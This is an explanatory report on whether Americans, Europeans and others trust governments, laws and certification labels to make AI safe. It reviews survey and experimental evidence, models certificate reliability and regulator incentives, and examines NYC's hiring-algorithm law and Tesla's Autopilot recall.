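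Many Americans who want more rules doubt that their government can make good ones. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. If this figure and Navigator's 66% both still hold, at least a third of Americans want more regulation but lack confidence in the government to provide it. This minimum is rough because the two surveys took place eight months apart.

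This may explain why independent experts came first, with 48%, when Navigator let people pick up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. A new federal agency got 33% and AI companies 21%. A law that gives the job to a distrusted ministry might therefore reassure people less than one that gives it to independent experts, even if the ministry would do it better.

### Which governments people trust to regulate AI

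The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 13,696 adults in 12 countries and territories between February and May whether they trusted China, the United States and the EU to regulate AI effectively. A median of 43% trusted China, 35% trusted the US and 34% trusted the EU. In spring 2025, the EU came first and China last, but Pew surveyed a different set of 25 countries, so the two surveys don't show that trust in the EU has fallen or that trust in China has grown.

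Trust in a regulator also seems to reflect people's overall view of the country. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. Greater knowledge of Chinese AI law is unlikely to explain this gap.

Trust in regulators may also depend on how much people know about AI. In Sri Lanka, 76% of people who had heard or read a lot about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 44% of those who had heard less. Pew notes that in most places with this pattern, less informed people were more likely to say they were unsure, so part of the difference may come from a lack of opinion rather than distrust of the EU.

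The 2026 survey covered 12 places, none of them in the EU, so it can't show whether the AI Act has reassured the people the Act protects.

### Would a law make people more comfortable?

The best-known evidence that laws reassure people is a nationally representative survey of 3,513 UK residents by two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In it, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022/23 (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025).

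People were predicting how they would feel about an imagined law, presumably one that worked. A real law comes with exceptions, delays and news stories about companies that broke it. People who think AI companies should obey safety laws may also have picked the answer that favours such laws to show their support, whether or not a law would change how they feel.

The ten-point rise means that more people expected laws to help, not that more people felt comfortable. Concern rose for all six uses of AI that both surveys asked about. People who are more worried have more to gain from reassurance, so the rise could have happened because people became less comfortable.

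The survey is better evidence of what people want the state to be able to do. In it, 88% of respondents thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of AI products that pose a risk of serious harm to the public. They want actual control (A), which a law could provide without reassuring the public.

To measure whether a law reassures people, researchers could ask them the same question about their comfort with AI before and after the law took effect, in countries with and without it. They could also tell a random half of participants what the law requires and compare the two halves' answers. Randomized experiments like this exist for certificates, but a certificate makes a claim about a single system rather than the many that a law covers.

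### Has the EU AI Act reassured Europeans?

A law can't directly reassure people who don't know about it. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* describes an older survey of 1,001 people by the pollster Forsa for the TÜV Association, which represents German inspection and certification companies. In the survey, 72% had never heard of the Act, and 68% had little or no trust that German and European policies would limit AI's negative effects through laws and regulations.

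These two groups must overlap, with at least 40% of respondents both unaware of Europe's main AI law and doubtful that laws would limit the harm. Their distrust can't have been based on the Act's contents. More Germans may have heard of the Act since, but it might not reassure them. It labels many uses of AI "high-risk", which could alarm people who had never thought of those uses as dangerous.

The Act could still reassure people indirectly. If it led companies to make their systems safer, people might have fewer bad experiences with AI and trust it more. A survey would then find higher trust even among people who had never heard of the Act.

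*Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States, and its main findings were the same in all four countries. This is only weak evidence that the Act had made little difference to how people felt. Europeans might have seen less risk than Americans if the Act had greatly reassured them, but the survey did not ask how comfortable people were before the Act, and officials and standards bodies were still working out the details of its requirements.

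### Forty-eight AI systems and three levels of risk

Lima and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the public agrees with how the Act sorts AI systems. The Act bans some uses, imposes mandatory requirements on high-risk ones and leaves most of the rest to voluntary standards. They recruited 1,421 people and analysed 1,413 responses. Each participant saw four systems drawn at random from 48, so each system received roughly 118 ratings. Of the 48, the Act bans ten, classes 26 as high-risk and treats 12 as minimal risk.

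Participants did not see these categories. They rated the risk that each system posed to 13 rights and values, such as health, equal treatment and democracy, from 0 (none) through 3 (moderate) to 6 (extreme). They then chose whether each system should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

On average, people rated the 48 systems as moderately risky. The average risk rating was highest for personal data (3.76) and lowest for the environment (2.57). People thought all 48 should be regulated, including tools that summarise books, but mostly opposed banning even those the Act prohibits. One of the prohibited systems uses someone's personality to estimate for the police how likely they are to commit a crime.

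But the ratings differed by tier. On eight of the 13 rights and values, people rated banned and high-risk systems as riskier than minimal-risk ones, but didn't rate the first two significantly differently from each other. On freedom of expression and democracy, they rated banned systems as riskier than the rest. So people partly agree with the Act about which systems are riskier. They disagree mainly about the minimal-risk tier, where they want rules and the Act relies on voluntary standards.

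The design probably exaggerates this disagreement. A person who knows little about an AI system can safely choose the middle of the scale, and "regulated in some way" is a similarly safe choice between a ban and no rules. That option also covers anything from a short notice to a full safety assessment, and participants didn't have to give anything up to choose it.

If the finding holds, the Act may not reassure people who learn how it works, because it has few requirements for an AI that answers emails by itself. Extending the requirements to every system might reassure them, but would do little for safety if the added systems were mostly harmless.

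### What a better poll would ask

A pollster could measure perceived control by asking people to imagine 100 cases in which an advanced AI system starts to cause serious harm, and to estimate in how many somebody would stop it in time. She could ask separately about the company that runs the system, the government and the respondents themselves, since people may have very different beliefs about each.

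Suppose the average answer for companies rose from 60 to 80 after a new law. The law would have reassured people, but whether the reassurance was justified would depend on how much control companies actually had. If actual control, as measured in drills, rose from 50% to 75%, the public's overconfidence would fall from 10 points to 5. If actual control stayed at 50%, overconfidence would triple to 30 points.

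Many people would have little basis for judging whether humans control AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans. Using AI may not help much, since Rutgers found that people's confidence rises faster with use than their knowledge does. A good poll would therefore let people answer "don't know" and report how many did, so that guesses aren't averaged into what looks like considered public opinion.

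## Do certificates and labels make people trust the right AI systems?

People say they trust an AI system more when it has a label. In the largest label experiment described here, reported trust rose by a little under one point on a seven-point scale. It is much less clear that labels lead people to trust the right systems, because in most of these experiments the researchers invented the AI system, the label or both. A label is also poor evidence of safety if assessors approve most of the unsafe systems they examine, because a certified system is then only slightly more likely to be safe than any other.

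### How much a label raises trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people whose ages and genders matched the Swiss population. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label for digital services, and rated both systems again as if each had earned it.

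With the label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose by about eight and five points, respectively. Even with the label, people trusted AI less with diagnoses, jobs and loans than they trusted unlabelled AI with music, routes and prices.

Scharowski and colleagues report effects of 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, but they used the standard deviation of the changes in people's ratings. The initial ratings of trust in high-stakes systems had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the nine-point rise is only about 0.3 of that standard deviation. The survey also had no control group, and participants could guess what the researchers expected because they rated a system, read about a label and then rated the system again.

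De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, addressed this problem by showing an invented label to only some participants. Most participants read about MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whether an applicant gets an interview. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence, its good intentions and their own intention to use it.

| Study | Participants | Effect on trust in competence | Effect on trust in intentions | Effect on intention to use |
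|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: simple label | 128 volunteers | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2: simple label | 232 volunteers, in three groups | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2: detailed label | the same 232 | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3: detailed label | 846 people, sampled to represent the UK | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The simple label's effect was about twice as large in the second study as in the first, although both studies used the same system and recruited mainly through social media. That is a reason not to rely on either figure. The third study had the largest and most representative sample, so it deserves the most weight. It found the smallest effect on intention to use.

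Even the third study may overstate what a label adds, because its comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label". The difference between the groups could therefore combine a gain from the label with a loss from this statement. Most products outside the laboratory carry no such statement.

The third study also tested how a label on one system affects people's views of another. Everyone rated two systems, and one group saw a label only on the first. That group rated the second system's competence at 3.92, compared with 4.21 in the group that had seen no labels, and was also less willing to use it. Labeling some systems can therefore reduce trust in a safe system that has no label because its developer cannot afford an assessment or has not applied for one.

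These measures all record what participants said they trusted or intended to do. No participant in either paper had to use a system or bear the consequences of a bad one.

### Does the extra trust match what the assessor checked?

The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria, covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people before the survey. Some pointed out that the label did not show how accurate an AI system was, and some thought this could lead to "blind trust". For example, a patient might have more faith in a diagnosis because the software encrypts her data, even though encryption does not make the diagnosis more accurate.

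Only 55% of the survey's participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, but 71% said they would be more likely to accept a decision from a labelled system. So at least 15% said the label would make them more likely to accept a decision, even though they did not agree that it addressed their concerns. Participants also misread parts of the label. Eleven of the 12 interviewees thought the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two thought so of the criteria for "fair user interaction".

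People may not look for evidence of accuracy. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025), participants rated short profiles of AI companies that differed in five ways. They put more trust in companies that explained their technology and listened to public feedback, and also in those that followed national or international standards. Technical performance and data quality had less influence. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the technology worked well enough, which a good certificate would test. The researchers left certificates out of the experiment because experts had advised them that AI certification did not yet have much empirical meaning.

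A label's presentation also affects trust. The detailed label in *Beyond Black Boxes* added a list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI and raised trust in MyJob's competence by about half a point more than the simple label did. Participants may have learned something from the list, or they may have thought a longer label looked more official, but the results don't show which.

Unlike a simple pass, a label with several levels can also warn people. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant with labels for low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. As the level rose, people trusted the products more, felt less anxious about them and would pay more for them. They trusted a product with no label about as much as one with an intermediate label. A developer with a low rating would therefore prefer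 to show no label, so a scheme with levels works best if developers must display their rating.

Pfeuffer also compared text labels with graphical ones. At the same levels of security and privacy, people trusted products with text labels more, though they would pay a larger premium for a better rating when the label was graphical. So some of the trust depended on the label's design rather than its rating. These were again stated preferences, and participants could not check a rating against a real product.

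### Do people act on a claim that somebody has checked?

*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people followed AI advice instead of asking whether they trusted it. Each of the 181 participants played a team leader filling a vacancy. They scored how well each of three applicants fitted the job, saw the AI system's score and could then revise their own.

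The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moved towards the AI's score, divided by the gap between her first score and the AI's. If she first gives an applicant 50, the AI recommends 80 and she settles on 60, she has moved 10 of the 30 points, so the weight is 0.33.

- With no added control, the average weight was 0.06.
- When participants could set the system's priorities, it was 0.30.
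- When a colleague had supposedly used the AI to prepare the advice, it was 0.25.
- When an experienced colleague had supposedly verified the AI's advice, it was 0.33.

In the example, someone with the average weight in the no-control group would have moved from 50 to about 52, and someone who believed in the verification to about 60. But nobody had verified anything. The colleague did not exist, the researchers had scripted the advice in advance, and the priority settings did not change it. The advice was no better in the groups that followed it more closely, so its quality cannot explain their extra reliance.

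Only the difference between the verification group and the no-control group passed the study's corrected threshold for significance (p = 0.011). The direct control group narrowly missed it (p = 0.023). But the verification and direct control groups had almost the same results (0.33 and 0.30), so the experiment gives no reason to think that verification persuades people more than control does. The paper also has a reporting problem, because the degrees of freedom in its main test do not fit a sample of 181. The study is useful because it recorded what people did, but the task was short and imaginary, and the exact figures need replication.

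### Trust in AI search when the links are wrong

Reference links in an AI-written search answer work a little like a certificate, because they suggest that the claims have support. Readers can check a link themselves, but usually not a certificate. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested whether people's trust depends on the links being right.

In March and April 2024, researchers had 4,927 US adults each read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on topics such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. One group saw the answers without links, and another saw them with links that worked like those on a real results page.

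Links had statistically significant but very small effects, raising trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. In the group that saw links, Li and Aral also varied whether an answer had its original links or included a broken, invalid or invented one. The faulty version lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

However, the researchers made the faulty version by replacing only one link per answer, in seven of the nine answers. They left the other two unchanged because Google's own links for those answers already included hallucinated references. The experiment therefore found that one more bad link made no detectable difference to trust, but it did not test whether people would trust an answer if every link failed. The text of each answer was also the same in both versions, so participants who kept trusting an answer were not necessarily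 trusting a false claim.

Links made people click more and spend longer on the answers. But any checking they did was not enough to lower average trust when a link was faulty. Among people who saw AI answers, those who trusted the answers more spent less time on them, though this is a correlation.

The same experiment also showed some participants a line under each answer giving the share of users who had found AI information on the topic helpful. The researchers picked the percentages at random, but people still trusted answers with low percentages less than answers with high ones. Other participants saw colours marking how well online evidence supported each statement. This highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, even though one version marked well-supported statements in green as well as doubtful ones in orange. A search company that wanted to be trusted would therefore have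 a reason to add links and leave out the highlighting.

### How much a certificate tells a buyer

A certificate's value as evidence depends on how often assessors certify unsafe systems. Suppose that half of 1,000 AI systems are safe, and that assessors certify 90% of the safe systems and 60% of the unsafe ones. They certify 450 safe systems and 300 unsafe ones, so 60% of the 750 certified systems are safe. For a buyer, the certificate raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to only 60%.

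Not having a certificate is more informative here than having one. Only 50 of the 250 systems without a certificate (20%) are safe, so a buyer who treated a certificate as a bonus and ignored its absence would miss the more useful evidence.

In general, if *q* is the share of systems that are safe, *s* the share of safe systems that assessors certify and *f* the share of unsafe systems that they certify, then

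probability that a certified system is safe = *qs* ÷ (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

With *q* at 50% and *s* at 90%, the result depends heavily on *f*:

| Share of unsafe systems certified (*f*) | Chance that a certified system is safe | Chance that an uncertified system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

A trust experiment with an imaginary system cannot show whether people make these distinctions. The nine-point rise in trust in the Swiss survey is not comparable to the ten-point rise in probability that a certificate from the weakest assessor justifies, because a trust rating is not a probability. Participants also did not know how often the label's auditors make mistakes, so they might have responded the same way to an assessor who certifies everyone.

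A weak certificate can also increase the number of unsafe systems that people use, even if it reduces the unsafe share. Suppose that without certificates, people adopt 400 of the 1,000 systems, 200 of them unsafe. With the weakest assessor in the table, they adopt 70% of certified systems and 20% of the rest, for a total of 575. The unsafe share falls from 50% to 43%, but the number of unsafe systems in use rises from 200 to 250.

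The calculation assumes that the assessment does not change the systems. An assessor who demands repairs can raise the share of certified systems that are safe. Auditors for the Digital Trust Label, for example, require a company to fix any failures they find before it gets the label. If repairs made half of the 300 unsafe systems safe, 80% of certified systems would be safe. A certificate that requires repairs could therefore be worth having even if the assessor is bad at telling safe systems from unsafe ones.

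### When the weakest providers apply first

The companies that apply for a voluntary certificate may not be typical. A well-known company with a good record gains little from a label, but an unknown company with a poor product may gain many customers. If assessors rarely refuse anyone, weak providers have the most reason to apply. This is an example of adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people its maker least wants.

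Suppose that 40% of the developers of safe systems apply and 80% of the developers of unsafe ones do. In the example with 1,000 systems, assessors now receive 200 safe systems and 400 unsafe ones. At the same pass rates of 90% and 60%, they certify 180 safe systems and 240 unsafe ones. Only 43% of certified systems are safe, compared with 55% of uncertified ones, so a buyer would do better to choose an uncertified system.

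With those pass rates, a certificate becomes evidence that a system is unsafe once unsafe developers are more than 1.5 times as likely to apply as safe ones. If a stricter assessor passed only 10% of unsafe applicants, 82% of certified systems would be safe, even with the same imbalance in applications. Many unsafe developers would probably also not apply, since they would expect to pay for an assessment and fail it.

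In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of trust seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. He attributed this to issuers that gave out seals without much checking. His result may not apply to an AI certificate that involves thorough tests, but it shows that adverse selection can occur in practice.

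A law that requires every developer to be assessed would remove adverse selection, because developers could no longer choose whether to apply. It would not improve the assessor, so the figure for a buyer would return to the 60% in the first example.

### Users, developers and regulators as players in a game

The arithmetic treats the assessor's error rates as fixed, but they depend on how hard the assessor tries. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study what makes it worthwhile for a regulator, which can include a private audit firm enforcing rules for a government, to do the job properly.

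Each of the three players has two options. The user either trusts an AI system and uses it, or avoids it. The developer either pays extra to make the system safe, or does not. The regulator either pays to enforce the rules, or does not. The table uses numbers from one of the paper's simulations, plus an assumed loss of 2 for a user of an unsafe system.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
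|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Trusts | Safe | Does not | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Does not | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stays away | Safe | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stays away | Safe | Does not | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stays away | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stays away | Unsafe | Does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

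Safety costs the developer 0.5, and a fine costs it 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it punishes someone. The regulator gets funding of 4 whenever people use AI, whether or not it enforces.

In every pair of rows, the regulator does better by not enforcing. Once regulators stop enforcing, a developer with trusting users earns 4 by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe, so it chooses to be unsafe. Users eventually stop trusting AI if unsafe AI harms them, as in the table, but they keep trusting it if unsafe AI is still of some use to them, even though no developer complies and no regulator enforces. A larger fine does not help, because developers pay it only if a regulator enforces the rules.

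In the model, the players copy others in the same role who are doing better, so successful habits spread through each group without anyone having to work any of this out.

One of the two remedies that Alalawi and colleagues examine is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers. With a reward of 2, regulators keep 1.5 after the cost of punishment. If everyone uses AI, enforcement is then worth its basic cost of 0.5 only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once enforcement has made enough developers comply, the rewards no longer cover its cost, so regulators stop enforcing and developers return to unsafe development. Some of the simulations repeat this cycle indefinitely. If unsafe AI harms users, trust often fails to develop.

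The other remedy is for users to trust a system only if its regulator has a good reputation. In the model, a regulator that does not enforce then loses its funding of 4 because nobody uses the AI. It gets 3.5 if it enforces and nothing if it doesn't, even when every developer is complying. When enforcement is cheap, the simulations settle into a state where users trust AI, developers build safe systems and regulators enforce the rules, whether unsafe AI is harmful or merely less useful.

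This remedy can fail if enforcement is expensive. In another simulation, enforcement costs 5, more than the funding it protects, so regulators have little reason to enforce the rules without a large reward. Users who insist on good regulation then also miss out on low-risk AI that would have benefited them.

The model makes the strong assumptions that users learn a regulator's true reputation for free, that they cannot choose between competing AI systems, and that developers cannot move to a country with weaker rules. It also does not fully capture the race between AI companies. In the model, a regulator's income depends on how many people use AI, which may fit a private auditor better than a government agency with a fixed budget.

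The experiments on trust make the assumption about reputation the hardest to accept. Participants relied more on advice that an imaginary colleague had checked, and they trusted search answers about equally whether or not the answers included an extra bad link. If a label makes people trust every system that carries it, its issuer has no more reason to check those systems properly than the regulators had in the first version of the model.

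Only some users need to be discerning, though. Suppose some check the regulator's reputation and the rest trust everything. Alalawi and colleagues did not model this mixture, but if all developers comply, a regulator that stops enforcing saves 0.5 and loses 4 times the share of users who check, so enforcement is worthwhile as long as more than one user in eight checks. Hospitals, large companies and journalists might be able to check for everybody else, particularly if they can see how an assessor reached its decisions.

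*Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) also tested a version of the game with language models as the players. The language models trusted and cooperated less than the mathematical model's agents, and conditional trust could make cooperation worse. The results varied between language models and are weak evidence of how people or regulators would behave, but they are a reason not to treat the second remedy as proven.

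### When a mark informs and when it only reassures

A certificate or label informs people if safe AI systems are much more likely to carry it than unsafe ones, and if people understand what the assessor checked. It only reassures them if almost every applicant can get it, or if they take a label for one quality, such as data security, as evidence of another, such as accuracy.

A label also has to remain accurate as the system changes. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two audits in that time, but a developer may update an AI system many times between audits. A label awarded to an old version is weak evidence about a new one unless the developer must report important changes and the assessor can withdraw the label.

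To test whether a label helps people trust the right systems, researchers would need real AI systems whose quality they had already measured. They could label some of the good systems and some of the bad ones, at error rates like those of a real assessor, and record which systems people relied on and how many mistakes resulted. If a label raised reliance on good and bad systems equally, it would have reassured people without helping them tell which systems were good.

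Buyers can learn something sooner about how strict an issuer is if it publishes how many applicants it refuses, how many it requires to fix their systems and how many certificates it later withdraws. An issuer that has assessed hundreds of AI systems and never refused one, required a fix or withdrawn a certificate is probably not checking very hard. A high refusal rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean only that many weak developers applied.

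## Have AI rules made AI safer so far?

There is not yet good evidence that any law written for AI has made AI systems safer. New York City's law on hiring algorithms let most employers avoid saying whether they used such algorithms. It is unclear whether Tesla's recall of its driver-assistance software made drivers supervise it better. Laws on the most capable AI models are mostly too new to judge, and some of the best-known AI rules are not in force yet.

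### What would count as evidence

A rule has made AI safer if AI does less harm than it would have done without the rule, or if AI systems and their overseers do better in tests. The comparison matters because harm also changes for other reasons. Suppose a new rule applies to one group of cars, and their crash rate falls from 10 to 7 per 100 million miles. Over the same period, the rate for similar cars outside the rule falls from 10 to 8. The effect of the rule is then

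(7 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −1,

so it prevented one crash per 100 million miles, not three. Even this estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the rule.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Those with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had a 49% lower rate of front-to-rear crashes than those with no crash-avoidance features. Those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, had a 54% lower rate than those with no features. The whole 54% should not be credited to cruise control, because cars without it already had most of that reduction. The researchers could not tell whether drivers had the features switched on when they crashed, and people who pay for them may drive differently.

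The number of audits companies publish or fines a regulator issues is much weaker evidence. It shows that a rule produced activity, which may not have prevented harm.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions in New York City. Since 5 July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit for any such tool they use, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They must also renew the audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell applicants about the tool.

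The main number in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

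The law also gives auditors and employers a lot of freedom. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may leave some historical data out of the audit, such as data from a particular period, if it discloses the omission. Two careful auditors could therefore reach different ratios for the same tool.

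*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audits and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 were using tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 were. The researchers could not work out the true rate, a problem they call "null compliance", because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers them and don't have to disclose a decision that it doesn't.

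The city's definition makes it easy for employers to justify disclosing nothing. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives an AI score the same weight as an interview is outside the law. A company can therefore avoid an audit by keeping its recruiters formally in charge. But recruiters told Surati and colleagues that AI influenced decisions well before the final choice.

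Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Those tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide the law did not apply to them. A jobseeker who saw only the published audits could therefore think hiring software in general is fairer than it is.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer protection department had found one possible violation, while state auditors who reviewed 32 companies found 17 that the department had missed.

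The 17 cases were only potential violations, so they don't give an exact detection rate. But a department that finds one problem where other reviewers find 17 is unlikely to deter many employers. As in the earlier game with users, developers and regulators, a larger fine would achieve little if employers rarely had to pay it.

According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department struggled most to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. It also handled complaints badly, but better handling might not have helped much, because applicants often did not know that an AI tool had screened them and so had no reason to complain.

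Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The department has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may be better now than these findings suggest.

None of this research measured whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. A researcher could compare hiring in New York City with hiring in nearby cities before and after July 2023, but she would need to know which employers used the software, and the law has not made most of them disclose it. The law may have helped applicants by prompting some employers to replace a biased tool before an audit. It may also have led others to give the AI's score slightly less weight so that the law wouldn't apply to them, which would not help applicants.

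### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front. The driver oversees the system and must watch the road and take over when necessary. In December 2023, after an investigation by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve this supervision. The recall was made under ordinary vehicle safety law rather than an AI law, but it is one of the most direct tests of whether a required safeguard makes people supervise automation better.

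NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 Tesla crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. Investigators set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little information. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

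NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. This produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Strictly speaking, these drivers trusted the system too much rather than overestimating their own power to intervene. But a driver who stops watching the road also loses much of her actual control, because she will notice a problem too late.

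Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, according to the AI Incident Database, but it sent out a software update over the internet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- An optional setting let drivers switch Autopilot on with one pull of a lever. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed down noticeably.
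- The system became stricter about attention when the car approached traffic lights and similar controls away from highways.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warning text became larger and moved closer to the driver's line of sight.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the software update by January 2026. This completion rate of 98.8% would be excellent for a recall that required a garage visit, but it doesn't show whether drivers paid more attention after the update.

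### Did the Autopilot update improve supervision?

NHTSA doubted the remedy enough to open a second inquiry on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the first. By early May it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. They fell into the same three types as the earlier ones:

| Type of crash | Crashes in the original investigation | Crashes with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
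| Driver accidentally switched off the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |

The mix of crash types hardly changed. If the update had made drivers much more attentive but done little about slippery roads, the share of crashes in which the car hit something in its path would probably have fallen. However, 20 crashes are too few to conclude much from, since the 95% confidence interval for the 45% in the first row runs from roughly 23% to 68%. An update that halved every type of crash would also have left the mix unchanged.

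NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven to tell whether crashes became rarer. Twenty crashes in 200 million miles on Autopilot would be twice the rate of 20 crashes in 400 million. It therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on and the update installed, with Autopilot on but no update, and with Autopilot off. It also asked for counts of the warnings that drivers received. Together with the crash reports, these figures could provide the comparison that is missing for the first 20 crashes, especially in weeks when only some cars had the update.

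When NHTSA's engineers tested the update with the camera inside the car covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. That is evidence that the update failed under one condition, but it doesn't show whether the update helped when the camera could see the driver. The engineers also found that drivers could turn off the optional one-pull setting while driving. In cars already on the road, the setting was off by default, and owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on. Drivers who don't think they need supervision are probably among the least likely to look for it.

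Some evidence suggests that reminders work in general. A study described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 over a month. Its lead author told CarExpert that escalating reminders were "very effective in getting drivers to change their behaviour", but that better safeguards were needed. As the title suggests, drivers can learn to satisfy a reminder without learning to watch the road. The study was small and did not compare the software before and after the recall.

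The second inquiry has taken a long time. In August 2024, NHTSA gave Tesla until 4 September to send some of the material it had requested (NHTSA, 2024). RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations* still listed the inquiry as open in spring 2026, but Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) did not include it in a list of five open Tesla investigations. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update worked.

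### A change of name and a self-driving taxi

California addressed drivers' beliefs about Autopilot more directly. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had broken the law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. Tesla avoided having its licences suspended by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

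A less misleading name could make drivers less overconfident without any change to the software, and it might save lives if drivers then watched the road. But Tesla changed its products as well as the name. According to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026), new Teslas in the US and Canada have come without basic Autopilot since 23 January 2026, and buyers who want the car to steer itself must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla has since sued the department.

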